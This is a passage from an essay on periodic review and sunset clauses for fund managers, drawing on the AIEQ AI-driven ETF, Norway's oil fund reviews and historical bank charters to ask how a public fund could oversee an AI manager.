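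The SEC has occasionally punished careless approvals. In 2015 it sanctioned the independent trustees of two small funds who had approved advisory contracts without receiving all the information they had asked for. An earlier case against Morgan Stanley's fund management company involved a fund that invested in Malaysia. From 1996 to 2007, the fund paid a local sub-adviser $1.8 million for advice. According to the SEC, the sub-adviser supplied only two monthly reports, based on public information, that Morgan Stanley had not requested and did not use. The board renewed the contract every year because Morgan Stanley told it that the sub-adviser was providing real services. In 2011 the company agreed to pay more than $3.3 million to settle the case.

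The Malaysian contract came up for renewal about ten times, and each time the directors relied on an account from the firm they were supposed to check. The directors of a public fund could make the same mistake with an AI manager if its supplier wrote the performance report, chose the comparisons and explained the failures. More frequent votes would not help unless someone independent had access to the trading records.

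Defenders of the system reply that dismissals would be rare if review worked. An adviser that fears the vote may cut its fee or replace a weak portfolio manager before the meeting, and then deserve its renewal. The officials who told Common Cause that state agencies improved before their sunset reviews described the same effect. But dismissals would also be rare if directors approved everything, so the renewal rate cannot show whether review works. Comparing stronger and weaker boards is more useful. In *Board Structure, Mergers, and Shareholder Wealth* (2007), Ajay Khorana, Peter Tufano and Lei Wedge found that boards with more independent directors tolerated less underperformance before merging a fund into another company's, especially when every director was independent. So some boards do respond to bad results, although they may close or merge the fund instead of voting against its adviser.

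### The renewal of an AI adviser in 2023

At least one board has held this vote on a firm that supplied AI-driven investment advice. The AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ), an exchange-traded fund, opened in October 2017. Its sub-adviser, EquBot, supplied a model, run on IBM's Watson platform, that chose the investments. According to ETF Managers Trust's *Annual Report* (2023), the model ranked American companies every day and picked roughly 30 to 200 with the greatest potential to rise over the next twelve months. The main adviser, ETF Managers Group, carried out the trades, so EquBot had less formal authority than an AI manager would, although the fund invested mainly on the basis of the model's results.

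In March 2023 the trustees unanimously renewed both firms' contracts for another year. They published their reasons in a filing that also covers a sister fund, the Etho Climate Leadership U.S. ETF (2023). The trustees considered factors close to those on the Gartenberg list: the quality of the services, the fund's performance, the adviser's costs and profits, the fees of similar funds, economies of scale and any other benefits to the two firms.

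The trustees concluded that they were satisfied with the quality of EquBot's services after reviewing its regulatory filing, its answers to a detailed questionnaire, its compliance program and its staff's experience in finance and AI. These are sensible checks on a company, but they provide little information about a model. The trustees did not report any test of the model itself, such as comparing its recommendations with those of a simpler method.

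They compared returns up to December 2022 with those of similar funds that the adviser had selected. In their published reasons, they didn't state whether they found the results good or bad, and noted only management's comment that the AI model "becomes more refined" over time.

That comment can be tested, since a model that improves should do better against the market as the years pass. According to the ETF Managers Trust report, $10,000 invested in AIEQ at its launch would have been worth about $13,100 in September 2022, six months before the vote. The same sum in the S&P 500, the fund's benchmark index of large American companies, would have grown to about $15,300, a difference of more than three percentage points a year. AIEQ beat the index in the years to September 2020 and 2021, but in the following year it lost 28 percent while the index lost about 15 percent.

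The model's behaviour had also changed. Portfolio turnover is the share of its holdings that a fund replaces in a year, so at a rate of 100 percent the fund replaces the equivalent of all of them.

| Year to September | AIEQ's return | Portfolio turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −2.3% | 129% |
| 2020 | 17.9% | 239% |
| 2021 | 34.0% | 540% |
| 2022 | −28.5% | 1,708% |
| 2023 | 4.2% | 2,719% |

In 2019 the fund took more than nine months to replace its holdings, and by 2022 it was doing so about every three weeks. Frequent trading raises costs that the fund's stated expense ratio excludes. A yearly review should catch a thirteenfold increase in turnover over three years. There may have been a good explanation for the increase, but the trustees did not mention turnover in their published reasons.

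The fee of 0.75 percent was lower than the average for similar funds, and the trustees counted this in the adviser's favour. At the same meeting they considered several funds whose fees were above average. According to the filing that includes the Etho Climate Leadership U.S. ETF, they accepted management's explanation that those funds had unusual strategies, which made the comparison less meaningful, and renewed those contracts too. The comparison can do little to change the result if trustees count a low fee in favour of renewal and accept an explanation for a high one.

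The trustees also decided that EquBot's profit did not matter, because ETF Managers Group paid EquBot out of its own fee after negotiating at arm's length. This is reasonable where a main adviser stands between the fund and the AI supplier. A government that paid the supplier directly would have no intermediary to negotiate on its behalf.

The trustees may still have been right to renew. Five years is a short time in which to tell skill from luck, and they may have discussed much more than they published. In the year to September 2023 the fund gained 4.2 percent while the index gained 21.6 percent, but the trustees could not have known this in March.

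EquBot lost its position as sub-adviser within a year because the trustees approved a plan to move AIEQ to another fund company, Amplify, in late January 2024. The board had not refused to renew EquBot's contract. Amplify ETF Trust's *Statement of Additional Information* (2024) names Toroso Investments as sub-adviser and describes a fund that seeks to track the AI Powered Equity Index, which EquBot provides. In autumn 2026, the Amplify ETFs website still listed EquBot as the index provider and put the fund's assets at about $111 million.

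EquBot's model therefore still determines which shares the fund buys, but EquBot is now classed as an index provider. Section 15 requires yearly approval for the firms that manage an index fund, but regulators have not generally treated index providers as advisers. The board must vote each year on Amplify and its sub-adviser, but it probably does not have to vote on EquBot. A government could accidentally create the same gap if its sunset clause covered only the fund's official "manager". The clause should cover any system whose output the fund has to follow, whatever the contract calls its supplier.

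### Investors can leave, but citizens cannot

*Taking Exit Rights Seriously* (John Morley and Quinn Curtis, 2010) argues that weak boards may do limited harm in a mutual fund because investors do not need the board's help. Investors in an ordinary mutual fund can redeem their shares on any business day for their portion of the portfolio's current value, so those who dislike the manager have little reason to campaign for a new one. Their departures also reduce the adviser's fee, which is a percentage of the fund's assets.

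AIEQ's investors did use this freedom. In the year to September 2022, they withdrew about $23 million more than they put in, roughly 14 percent of the fund's assets at the start of the year. The board renewed the contracts unanimously six months later. But in the next year, when the fund trailed the index by 17 percentage points, investors bought as many new shares as they redeemed. Withdrawals do seem to discipline managers, but slowly, since many investors do not follow their funds closely.

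Citizens cannot withdraw their share of a national fund. If Norwegians lost confidence in the oil fund's manager, they could not move their portion to a competitor, so the manager's budget would not shrink and their dissatisfaction would not show up in any daily figure. They would have to rely on elections, the press and whatever formal review the law provided. A review that is tolerable as a backup in a mutual fund, where investors can leave, would therefore be the main safeguard in a public fund.

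Part of the defence still applies. An AI manager's supplier would presumably want to keep a valuable contract, so it might cut its fee or fix a fault before the renewal date. But the threat of non-renewal has to be believable, and in mutual funds much of the pressure that boards do not apply comes from investors who leave. Citizens cannot leave a national fund, so it lacks that pressure, but it also avoids a rush of withdrawals after a bad year. Its board can therefore wait for better evidence before it acts.

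### What happens after a dismissal

Pension plans offer a test of whether the board of a public fund should dismiss managers more often. Their sponsors, the employers and public bodies that run them, hire and fire outside investment firms fairly regularly. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (2008), Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal studied decisions made by about 3,400 American sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Their data included 8,755 decisions to hire a firm, which involved $627 billion, and 869 decisions to fire one, which involved $105 billion.

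Sponsors tended to hire firms that had beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin in previous years. On average, the extra returns disappeared after the hiring. Sponsors fired firms for reasons including poor performance, mergers and the departure of key staff. The fired firms did not continue to do badly, and some beat their benchmarks afterwards.

Goyal and Wahal then looked at cases in which a sponsor replaced one firm with another, and compared the two firms' returns. The sponsors' returns would have been no different if they had kept the old firms. They would also have avoided the cost of the change, since a new manager usually sells much of the old portfolio and buys another.

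Scott Stewart and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion from different data in *Absence of Value* (2009). They tracked the money that institutional investors moved between investment products and found that the products that received money went on to do worse than the products that lost it. The most likely explanation for both results is that several years of good or bad returns are largely luck, so a sponsor who acts on them tends to hire firms whose luck is about to end.

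AIEQ's record shows how misleading a few years of returns can be. The fund returned 2.9 percent a year in the five years to September 2023 and, according to figures from Amplify ETFs, 18.6 percent a year over the next three. The improvement is not good evidence of new skill, because American shares also rose steeply for much of that period and the fund had changed from daily selection to an index that EquBot revises monthly. But if trustees had dismissed EquBot in 2023 because of its returns, they could not have been confident that a replacement would do better.

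These findings count against renewing or dismissing an AI manager mainly on its recent returns, though legislators and newspapers would find those figures easiest to use. A board could still dismiss it for other reasons, such as costs, breaches of the mandate or unexplained changes in behaviour, which are much easier to observe reliably than skill. The increase in AIEQ's turnover was a clearer reason to question its model than any single year's return.

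## Norway's four-yearly review of its fund manager

Norway's Ministry of Finance reviews the manager of the country's oil fund every four years, but parliament never has to renew the manager's authority. This means that the authority cannot lapse by accident, and also that a government can read a critical report and do nothing.

### Who owns, instructs and runs the fund

The Government Pension Fund Global belongs to the Norwegian people, and withdrawals from it will cover about 27 percent of the central government's budget in 2026. The Storting, Norway's parliament, has made the Ministry of Finance responsible for the fund but endorses the most important decisions itself, such as keeping 70 percent of the benchmark in equities. According to the ministry's annual white paper on the fund, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), Norges Bank chooses investments independently, which keeps those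 choices at arm's length from politicians.

The bank has less freedom than that independence suggests, because the mandate limits expected relative volatility, a forecast of how far the fund's return will stray from the benchmark's. At the present limit of 1.25 percentage points, the two returns should stay within 1.25 points of each other in about two years out of three. In September 2025 Norges Bank was using 0.41 points, about a third of the limit. The ministry estimates that about 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the benchmark, so the regular reviews are mostly about the other 3 percent. An AI manager with the same mandate could do only limited good or harm compared with the politicians who set the share of equities.

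As of September 2025, the bank had in turn divided the portfolio into 292 smaller mandates, 118 of them with outside firms. The bank's managers can enlarge, shrink or end any mandate at any time. An AI system would probably start by managing one of these mandates, and the ministry's review would then cover it only as a small part of the bank's overall result.

### The review of 2025 and 2026

The latest review began on 6 June 2025, when the ministry wrote to Norges Bank. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, the ministry asked about the bank's risk-taking, results and strategies, its investments in real estate and renewable energy, and how it had paid for those investments. The ministry also asked two academics at the Norwegian School of Economics, Trond Døskeland and André Wattø Sjuve, for an independent assessment.

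The bank sent its own analysis, and the academics submitted their report on 1 December. Døskeland and Sjuve (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund (GPFG)*, concluded that active management had created substantial value. Between 1998 and 2024 it added about 611 billion kroner before costs and 402 billion after. The fund fell behind its benchmark in only seven of those 27 years. Most of the data came from the manager, as it did when Morgan Stanley's directors kept renewing the Malaysian contract. But these reviewers also obtained unpublished figures, which let them examine each strategy separately, and their conclusions were public.

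The finance minister and the fund's chief executive discussed the findings with them at an open seminar in January 2026. In its white paper of 27 March, the ministry called the bank's active management satisfactory overall, wanted some active management to continue and left the limit at 1.25 points.

That day's press release, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund* (2026), stated that the fund would be 400 to 600 billion kroner smaller without active management, a difference of roughly 2 to 3 percent of its value. The range comes from the treatment of costs, not from a margin of error. The upper figure leaves out management costs and the lower one deducts all of them, although a fund that followed the index would also have had some staff and system costs.

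The result also depends on the years chosen. Døskeland and Sjuve found that the fund beat its benchmark by an average of 0.24 points a year before costs in the four years to 2024. It trailed the benchmark in 2023 and 2024, so the whole gain came from 2021 and 2022. Adding 2025, when it trailed by 0.28 points, lowers the average to about 0.14. The ministry's average for the past twenty years is 0.12 points, half the average since 1998. The fund must therefore have beaten its benchmark by about half a point a year in its first eight years, when it was much smaller and other people ran it.

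Parliament's finance committee held an open hearing on 5 May with the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, the central bank governor, Ida Wolden Bache, and Tangen, the fund's chief executive. Its report, Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Statens pensjonsfond 2026*, records that every member except the left-wing Red Party's wanted to keep the present model. The parties disagreed more sharply about what the fund should own. The Socialist Left, the Red Party, the Greens and the Liberals wanted the government to check the portfolio against the fund's rule on weapons and to make the manager's votes follow its own climate expectations more closely. The Socialist Left and the Red Party also proposed stricter rules on companies that sell arms to states at war.

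If the bank's authority had been due to expire that spring, parliament would almost certainly have renewed it, since the supporters had far more votes than they needed. A sunset clause would matter more in a year when the fund had lost a lot of money and the parties were more evenly divided. The ministry says the reviews are meant to strengthen confidence in the management and make it easier to keep to a long-term strategy when results are weak. By that standard, a review that ends with no change can be a success.

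### Telling skill from luck

Four years of returns are too few to show whether a manager has skill, and some arithmetic with the information ratio shows why. The ratio is *a*/*s*, where *a* is the average yearly gain over the index and *s* is its variability. After *n* years, luck still leaves an uncertainty of about *s*/√*n* in the average. Dividing the average by this uncertainty gives the t-statistic, which measures how clearly the record stands out from luck:

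t = *a* ÷ (*s*/√*n*) = information ratio × √*n*

Statisticians commonly ask for a t-statistic of about 2, which a manager without skill would reach only about 2 percent of the time. A manager with a true ratio of 0.25 has an expected t-statistic of 0.5 after four years and 2 after 64 years. Even after 64 years, about half of such managers would fall short of 2, because 2 is their average result.

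| True information ratio | Expected t-statistic after 4 years | Years needed to expect 2 | Chance of trailing the index over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no skill) | 0 | never | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 64 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 16 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 2% |

The last column shows what would happen if a government dismissed every manager who trailed the index over a four-year term. The government would dismiss almost a third of the managers with a ratio of 0.25 and keep half of those with no skill. These figures assume that one year's luck is independent of the next year's and that extreme results are rare, but neither assumption fully holds in real markets.

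Døskeland and Sjuve put Norges Bank's information ratio for 2021 to 2024 at 0.51 before costs and 0.41 after, which they regard as solid. But the t-statistics are about 1.0 and 0.8, and a manager without skill would do at least as well as the better figure about 15 percent of the time. The longer record, with 20 good years out of 27, is more convincing. If each year were a fair coin toss, a manager would do at least that well only about 1 percent of the time.

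Counting good years ignores the size of the gains and losses, though, and a few bad years can lose more than many good ones earn. Norges Bank notes that the strategies with the steadiest gains can swing more widely when markets are in turmoil. Some of the gain has little to do with predicting prices. The fund earns fees by lending out its securities, and it saves money by not trading mechanically every time the index changes. Norwegians benefit from this money as much as from any other, but it is better evidence of the advantages of size than of good judgement about companies.

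Daily or monthly prices would not show a manager's skill any sooner than yearly returns, even though four years contain 48 months. A month's average gain over the index is one twelfth of a year's, while its variability is smaller only by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. The monthly information ratio is therefore about 3.5 times smaller than the yearly one, but the square root of the number of observations is 3.5 times larger, so the two changes cancel out. In simpler terms, the average gain over four years depends on how far the fund finished ahead of the index, whatever prices did along the way. Frequent prices do improve the estimate of variability. They can reveal within months that a manager is taking more risk than before, but not whether the extra risk will improve returns.

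Reviewers can also divide the portfolio into strategies and examine each one. This adds evidence if the strategies are independent, but it creates more chances to mistake luck for skill. If none of the bank's 292 mandates had a skilled manager, about seven would still reach a t-statistic of 2.

Døskeland and Sjuve therefore also compared each strategy with the reasons the bank had given for it. They asked whether the strategy used an advantage that the fund had and other investors lacked, such as its size or its ability to wait. This led to one of their main criticisms, which was that the bank had at times held fewer equities than the benchmark. Doing so reduced returns, and they found it hard to justify for an investor that can wait out a fall in the market. The criticism would have had some merit even if holding fewer equities had raised returns. A review of an AI manager could use the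 same approach if someone had recorded the reasons for its strategies before the results were known.

### How long it took to correct the real estate strategy

Real estate was the clearest failure, and it is a fair test of whether a review leads to correction when the manager's mandate does not expire. The ministry allowed the fund to buy property in 2010 and made it 5 percent of the benchmark. The bank bought mainly offices and shops in a few large cities, including New York, London and Paris. In 2017 the ministry took property out of the benchmark and let the bank decide how much to own, up to 7 percent of the fund. The bank sells shares and bonds to pay for buildings, so it now compares the buildings' returns with those of the securities it sold.

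Measured this way, property lowered the fund's return by 0.13 points a year in the five years to September 2025, or about 28 billion kroner a year at the fund's present size. Property made up only 3.4 percent of the fund at the end of the period, so it must have trailed the shares and bonds by nearly 4 points a year. Norges Bank blamed remote work, online shopping and higher interest rates, but also its own choices of countries, cities and sectors. The individual buildings it picked within its chosen districts did worse too.

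The bank wrote that it was not satisfied and changed its strategy. It dropped its fixed list of cities, planned to invest in more kinds of property and make more use of outside specialists, and tied the mix of securities it sells to the risk of each building. European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* dates the change to November 2025, in the middle of the review. But the bank had already merged its real estate department with its equity department in January and hired a new head of real estate in the spring, before the ministry sent its letter.

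It is unclear how much of this the review caused. The bank knew that a review was due and may have wanted to have its answer ready. Some American state agencies likewise improved before their sunset reviews. The bank may also just have been reacting to its losses. The manager made the correction, and the ministry noted it with approval four months later.

In 2022 an earlier expert group, made up of Rob Bauer, Charlotte Christiansen and Døskeland, warned the ministry that if property stayed outside the benchmark, they would "seriously doubt the long-term viability" of the bank's investments in buildings, IPE reported. If the ministry wanted property in order to spread risk, they advised putting it back in the benchmark. The ministry left it outside, and the overhaul came more than three years later.

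A sunset clause for the whole mandate would probably not have helped. No sensible parliament would take a fund of 21 trillion kroner away from its manager because 3 percent of it had done badly, and the bank would have known this. An expiry date on the permission to buy property would have been a more credible threat. The ministry would have had to decide in 2022 whether to renew it, and a refusal would have stopped new purchases without disturbing the rest of the fund.

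### What earlier reviews changed

The reviews have changed the manager's terms several times but have never replaced the manager, which has run the fund for almost thirty years. The first group of experts reported in 2009. Døskeland and Sjuve note that the ministry reduced the limit on deviations after the financial crisis.

In the second review, in 2014, Andrew Ang of Columbia Business School, Michael Brandt of Duke University and David Denison, a former head of Canada's largest pension investor, instead urged the ministry to give the bank more freedom, starting with real estate, according to IPE. The ministry raised the limit from 1 to 1.25 percentage points in 2016 and gave the bank discretion over property in 2017. Since then, property has returned less than the securities the bank sold to pay for it. The episode shows that experts can recommend a change that turns out badly, although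 the bank had also bought offices under the old rules and might have done no better if they had stayed in force.

In 2018 reviewers advised the ministry to keep active management, although some other experts wanted the fund to follow the index. A separate report for the ministry recommended private equity, or shares in companies not listed on a stock exchange, and the bank asked to invest up to 4 percent of the fund in it, IPE reported. The fund still has no general permission to buy such shares. The 2022 reviewers asked for a clear target for active returns and wanted the ministry to find out why the bank used so little of its limit. The mandate still has no target, and the bank's expected deviation fell from 0.50 points in 2021 to 0.41 in 2025.

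The ministry has taken some advice and ignored much of it. The main weakness of a review with no expiry date attached is that the ministry can ignore advice with little consequence. This can also be an advantage, because the ministry can reject a fashionable idea without putting the fund's management at risk. Publication puts some of the pressure on the ministry that a deadline would, since anyone can now compare the 2022 warning about property with the results for 2025.

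The reviewers come from a rather small group. Ang took part in the first two reviews and Døskeland in the last two, so Døskeland was partly judging a policy he had already advised on. That experience surely helps with a fund this complicated. But if an AI manager had a fault that its first reviewers did not think to look for, the same people might well miss it again four years later.

Norges Bank supports fixed review dates and has no objection to four years, but it suggested that the ministry could leave somewhat more time between reviews because some strategies take so long to show results. Skill is easier to tell from luck over a longer period, which is a reason to wait longer before judging returns, but not before checking costs, risk or breaches of the mandate.

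### The suspension of the ethics rules

The fixed schedule has more or less confined politics over the limit on active management to the review dates. The ministry has not changed that limit since 2016, even after the fund fell below its benchmark three years in a row. The rules on which companies the fund may own have been subject to much more political intervention between reviews.

Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics looked for companies linked to serious abuses or to forbidden products such as nuclear weapons. It could recommend that Norges Bank exclude a company or place it under observation, and the bank's board decided. At the end of 2024, the fund was excluding 104 companies on the council's advice, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant's 'Ethical' Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*.

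In 2025 the fund sold its shares in five Israeli banks and in Caterpillar, an American maker of heavy machinery. In September the US State Department said it was "very troubled" (Pension Pulse, *Norway's GPFG Gains 15.1% in 2025*, 2026). More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States. Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* reports that Stoltenberg suspended the rules because of tension between expectations in Norway and the fund's position abroad. Dingsøyr (*Johansen har klare krav til nye regler for oljefondet*, Klassekampen, 2026) ties the suspension directly to the exclusion of Caterpillar over its role in Israel's warfare.

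Stoltenberg told parliament on 23 October that the ethical framework needed a review, and parliament voted for one on 4 November. Three days later the ministry appointed a committee and replaced the guidelines with temporary ones. The council could still investigate companies and report its findings to the bank, but it could no longer recommend exclusions. The bank could talk to the companies, vote at their meetings or sell shares within its ordinary mandate. Meanwhile, Døskeland and Sjuve were finishing a report on active management that the ministry had planned months before. The scheduled review had no bearing on the dispute, which began with a war and a complaint from a foreign government.

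The committee, under former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on time on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (Norwegian School of Economics, 2026) describes the committee's main proposals. The council would still judge whether a company poses a serious ethical risk, but Norges Bank alone would decide how to respond. The bank would normally try to influence the company first and exclude it only if that failed. The fund could also buy shares in makers of nuclear weapons based in countries that are allied with Norway and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in practice means the United States, Britain and France. The committee would keep most of the climate rules but let financial concerns outweigh ethical ones in some cases, according to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026).

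The proposals would move ethical decisions further from politicians and closer to the manager. One argument for this is that a foreign government may be less inclined to treat a central bank's choice as Norwegian foreign policy. If the manager were an AI system, however, the change would have it make judgements that many citizens would want people to make, such as whether a company's part in a war is bad enough to sell its shares.

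*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) quotes Oda Indgaard of the Greens calling the proposal on nuclear weapons "completely crazy". The Liberals and the Socialist Left also objected. The Conservatives called the report a good starting point, and only the Progress Party was clearly in favour. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that the government would make its own proposal after a public consultation. According to the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions (LO, 2026), Stoltenberg has told the trade unions to expect a new framework from 2027.

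Although the committee had a deadline, the temporary guidelines have no end date and apply until a new framework is in place. If the parties cannot agree on one, the council will remain unable to recommend exclusions. Parties that want exclusions back therefore have to build a majority, while those content with the pause can wait. If the temporary guidelines had been set to expire on 15 October 2026, the parties that wanted to keep the pause would have needed the majority, because the old rules would have returned that day unless parliament had agreed on something else. A government that suspends part of an AI manager's mandate in an emergency could use a sunset clause in this way to keep the emergency rules from becoming permanent through inaction.

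The parties that object can still bargain over the budget. Labour governs without a majority and needs both the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass it. Either party could ask for a concession on the ethics rules in return for its votes, although neither is known to have done so. The budget comes up for a vote every year, so giving the manager authority without an expiry date does not fully protect the fund from hold-up.

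## Bank charters in Britain and the United States

In the eighteenth century, Parliament granted the Bank of England its privileges for a limited term. The Bank wanted to keep them, so British governments could bargain with it more directly than Norwegian parties can over the oil fund, where they can ask for concessions during the yearly budget talks. The United States gave each of its first two national banks a twenty-year charter, and neither bank won a renewal. All three banks had a lot of money to bargain with, unlike a licensing board.

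### What the Bank of England paid

Parliament founded the Bank of England in 1694 to pay for a war against France. Investors lent the government £1.2 million at 8 percent interest, and in return Parliament let them run a bank that issued its own notes. The investors could not demand their money back. From August 1705, the government could dissolve the Bank by giving a year's notice and repaying the loan.

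Parliament renewed the charter nine times over the next 150 years. *Paying for privilege* (Broz and Grossman, 2004) describes what each side obtained.

| Charter | Earliest end date | What the government obtained | What the Bank obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1694 | 1705 | £1.2 million loan at 8% | The right to run a bank and issue notes, with limited liability |
| 1697 | 1710 | A buyer for about £800,000 of its debt, then selling at a 40% discount | A ban on any other chartered bank; exemption from tax on profits |
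| 1708 | 1732 | £400,000 loan without interest | A ban on banks with more than six partners |
| 1713 | 1742 | Help in circulating £1.2 million of short-term government bills | Ten more years and a fee of £8,000 a year |
| 1742 | 1764 | £1.6 million loan without interest | Confirmation of its exclusive privileges |
| 1764 | 1786 | £110,000 fee and a £1 million loan at 3% for two years | The same bans for 22 more years |
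| 1781 | 1812 | £2 million loan at 3% for three years | The same privileges for 26 more years |
| 1800 | 1833 | £3 million loan without interest for six years | The same privileges for 21 more years |
| 1833 | 1855 | Permission for rival deposit banks in and around London | 22 more years and repayment of £3.7 million, a quarter of the government's debt to it |
| 1844 | 1855 | Separation of the Bank's note issue from its other business | Confirmation of its monopoly of note issue |

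Strictly speaking, these charters had no sunset clause. If Parliament did nothing, the Bank kept its privileges, and it continued after 1855 without another renewal. The end date only gave the government the power to revoke them, and new loans from the Bank made that power more expensive to use. By 1833 the government owed the Bank about £14.7 million, twelve times the original sum, and would have had to repay it all to close the Bank.

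Broz and Grossman explain the limited terms by uncertainty, since a limited term let both sides reopen the bargain when circumstances changed. The government could not predict how many wars it would have to pay for or how profitable the Bank's privileges would become, and the Bank could not predict its competitors. In 1695 Parliament chartered a rival, the Land Bank, which never opened because its promoters failed to raise enough money. The Bank's first charter did not rule out rivals, so its directors used the next renewal to secure a ban on other chartered banks.

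Broz and Grossman estimated how likely Parliament was to replace the Bank of England's charter in any given year. A one-percentage-point worsening in the government's budget balance, measured against revenue and spending combined, raised the likelihood by about 7 percent. A 1 percent rise in the Bank's share price over the previous year raised it by 13 percent, which suggests that ministers asked for more when the monopoly looked more valuable.

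In an average war year, the balance was about ten points worse than usual. The paper reports that this made renewal 50 percent more likely, but its underlying estimate implies that the likelihood roughly doubled.

Nine renewals are a small sample for a statistical model. Six of them came in war years, but Britain was at war for 46 percent of the period, so six or more would fall in war years by chance about one time in five. The size of the deficits is better evidence, but as Broz and Grossman acknowledge, governments may have spent more before a renewal because they expected a loan. Their model also does not explain the renewal of 1833, when Britain was at peace and the government could borrow from the public through bonds.

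Members of Parliament knew that they were selling the Bank of England its charter. In 1781, five years before the charter could end, the prime minister, Lord North, proposed to extend it in return for a loan of £2 million at 3 percent. Britain was fighting in America, and North wanted to pay off expensive navy debts. He estimated that the public would gain £300,000 to £500,000. George Savile, a member for Yorkshire, answered that the government was selling several millions in monopoly profits "for the paltry sum of £150,000", which is the saving on a three-year loan of £2 million at 2.5 points below the market rate. Savile also wanted to wait for peace, when the government could get better terms. The House of Commons passed the bill by 109 votes to 30.

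Savile was probably right about the timing. The Bank's shares tended to rise after a renewal, and seem to have risen more after early renewals, when deficits were largest. A government that urgently needed money could get a loan from the Bank, but the Bank could charge more for it.

The loans did serve a public purpose. O'Brien and Palma (2023), in *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state*, argue that the Bank helped Britain reach a dominant position in the world. But the bargain between the Bank and the government also harmed the customers of provincial banks, who had no part in it. The limit of six partners kept those banks small for more than a century, and contemporaries partly blamed the banks' weakness for the financial crisis of 1825.

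### The single vote of 1811

Alexander Hamilton modelled the first Bank of the United States on the Bank of England. Congress chartered it in 1791 for twenty years, and the government owned a fifth of its $10 million capital. Unlike the Bank of England's charter, this one would expire if legislators did nothing.

The shareholders of the First Bank of the United States asked for a renewal of its charter in 1808, and Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin recommended one in 1809. According to Hill, in *The First Bank of the United States*, Congress did not act until January 1811, and the charter was due to expire that year. The House then rejected the renewal by one vote. The Senate split 17 to 17, the ABA Banking Journal reports, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the bank.

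The bank would probably have survived under an open-ended charter. Its opponents would have needed to pass a repeal through both chambers and have it signed by President James Madison, whose Treasury secretary wanted to keep the bank.

Many opponents had objected to the bank for the same reasons in 1791. They thought the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a bank, and they disliked the bank's concentration of economic power and its foreign shareholders. The bank's record over twenty years could do little to address these objections.

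State banks had a more practical reason to want the charter to lapse. The national bank collected their notes and could demand gold or silver for them at any time, which limited how much they could lend. They lobbied against renewal and gained from its defeat. Their number rose from 117 to 143 within a year, according to the encyclopedia article *Bank of the United States*. Rival suppliers and conventional fund managers would also have reason to campaign against an AI manager's renewal, however well it had performed.

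The lapse soon proved inconvenient. The War of 1812 with Britain left the country heavily in debt, and many state banks stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver. Madison, who had opposed the first bank in 1791, came to accept that the country needed another. He signed the charter of a second Bank of the United States in April 1816, about five years after Congress had failed by one vote to renew the first bank's charter.

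### Nicholas Biddle's contraction of credit

The second bank also had a twenty-year charter, but it was much larger. It had $35 million in capital and eventually 25 branches, and it made about a fifth of the country's bank loans, according to the Economic Historian's *The Second Bank of the United States*. Nicholas Biddle ran it from 1823. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Monster of Chestnut Street* reports that most scholars agree the bank made the economy more stable in those years.

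The bank applied for renewal in January 1832, four years early and in an election year. Congress passed the bill, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed it in July, and the bank's supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Hill recounts in *The Second Bank of the United States* that the dispute was prominent in that year's election, which Jackson won.

Jackson's veto message warned against concentrating power in "a few men irresponsible to the people" (quoted in Wells, 2023, *The Bank War*). Good management would not meet this objection, since a well-run bank would only become more powerful. Biddle's letters suggest that Jackson had reason to worry. In 1837 Biddle told a friend that he had exercised "more personal authority than any President habitually enjoys" (Biddle, in *Correspondence of Nicholas Biddle*).

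Jackson took his victory as approval of the veto and decided to move the government's deposits to state banks. His Treasury secretary, William Duane, refused to give the order, so Jackson replaced him with Roger Taney, who gave it. By late 1833 most of the money had been moved. Biddle responded by limiting new loans and calling in old ones, and merchants in several cities soon ran short of cash.

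Historians have long argued about Biddle's motives. Some contraction was unavoidable, because a bank that loses a large depositor has less to lend. Biddle's bank also faced a hostile Treasury and the end of its charter in 1836. In August 1833, before the order, he wrote to Senator Daniel Webster that he had told the branches to stop increasing their loans, in case of a sudden attack. He expected the measure to be temporary. In October he asked the head of the New York branch to reduce lending "quietly and imperceptibly", to avoid causing alarm. That request is hard to reconcile with a wish to frighten Congress.

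But Biddle also had political aims from early on. In July 1833 he told the same man that, once the bank began to act, its measures would "crush the Kitchen Cabinet at once", meaning Jackson's informal advisers. In January 1834 he wrote to the president of the Boston branch: "Nothing but the evidence of suffering abroad will produce any effect in Congress." By "abroad" he meant in the country at large. If the bank eased credit, he argued, its enemies would cite the relief as proof that removing the deposits had done no harm. He expected "firm restriction" to lead eventually to a new charter.

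Hill also treats the contraction as an attempt to turn the public against Jackson, but leaves open whether the bank could have replaced the lost deposits. The letters suggest that the bank began the contraction mainly as a precaution and continued it to apply pressure. If the bank had only been protecting itself, it would have had no reason to fear that relief would help its opponents.

Even the bank's friends urged Biddle to relent. Samuel Swartwout, the customs collector in New York, wrote in November 1833 that the shortage of money there was dreadful. "Its power has been shown, now let its mercy be manifested," he advised. Webster thought the bank should reduce its loans slowly and ease off where people were suffering badly.

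Webster was hardly a neutral adviser. In December 1833, while a senator, he told Biddle that he had declined to act as a lawyer against the bank, although his retainer "has not been renewed, or refreshed as usual". He added that if the bank wanted to keep its relationship with him, it might send the usual payment. Hill reports that Biddle was also willing to let the bank lend to his friends while refusing less friendly people.

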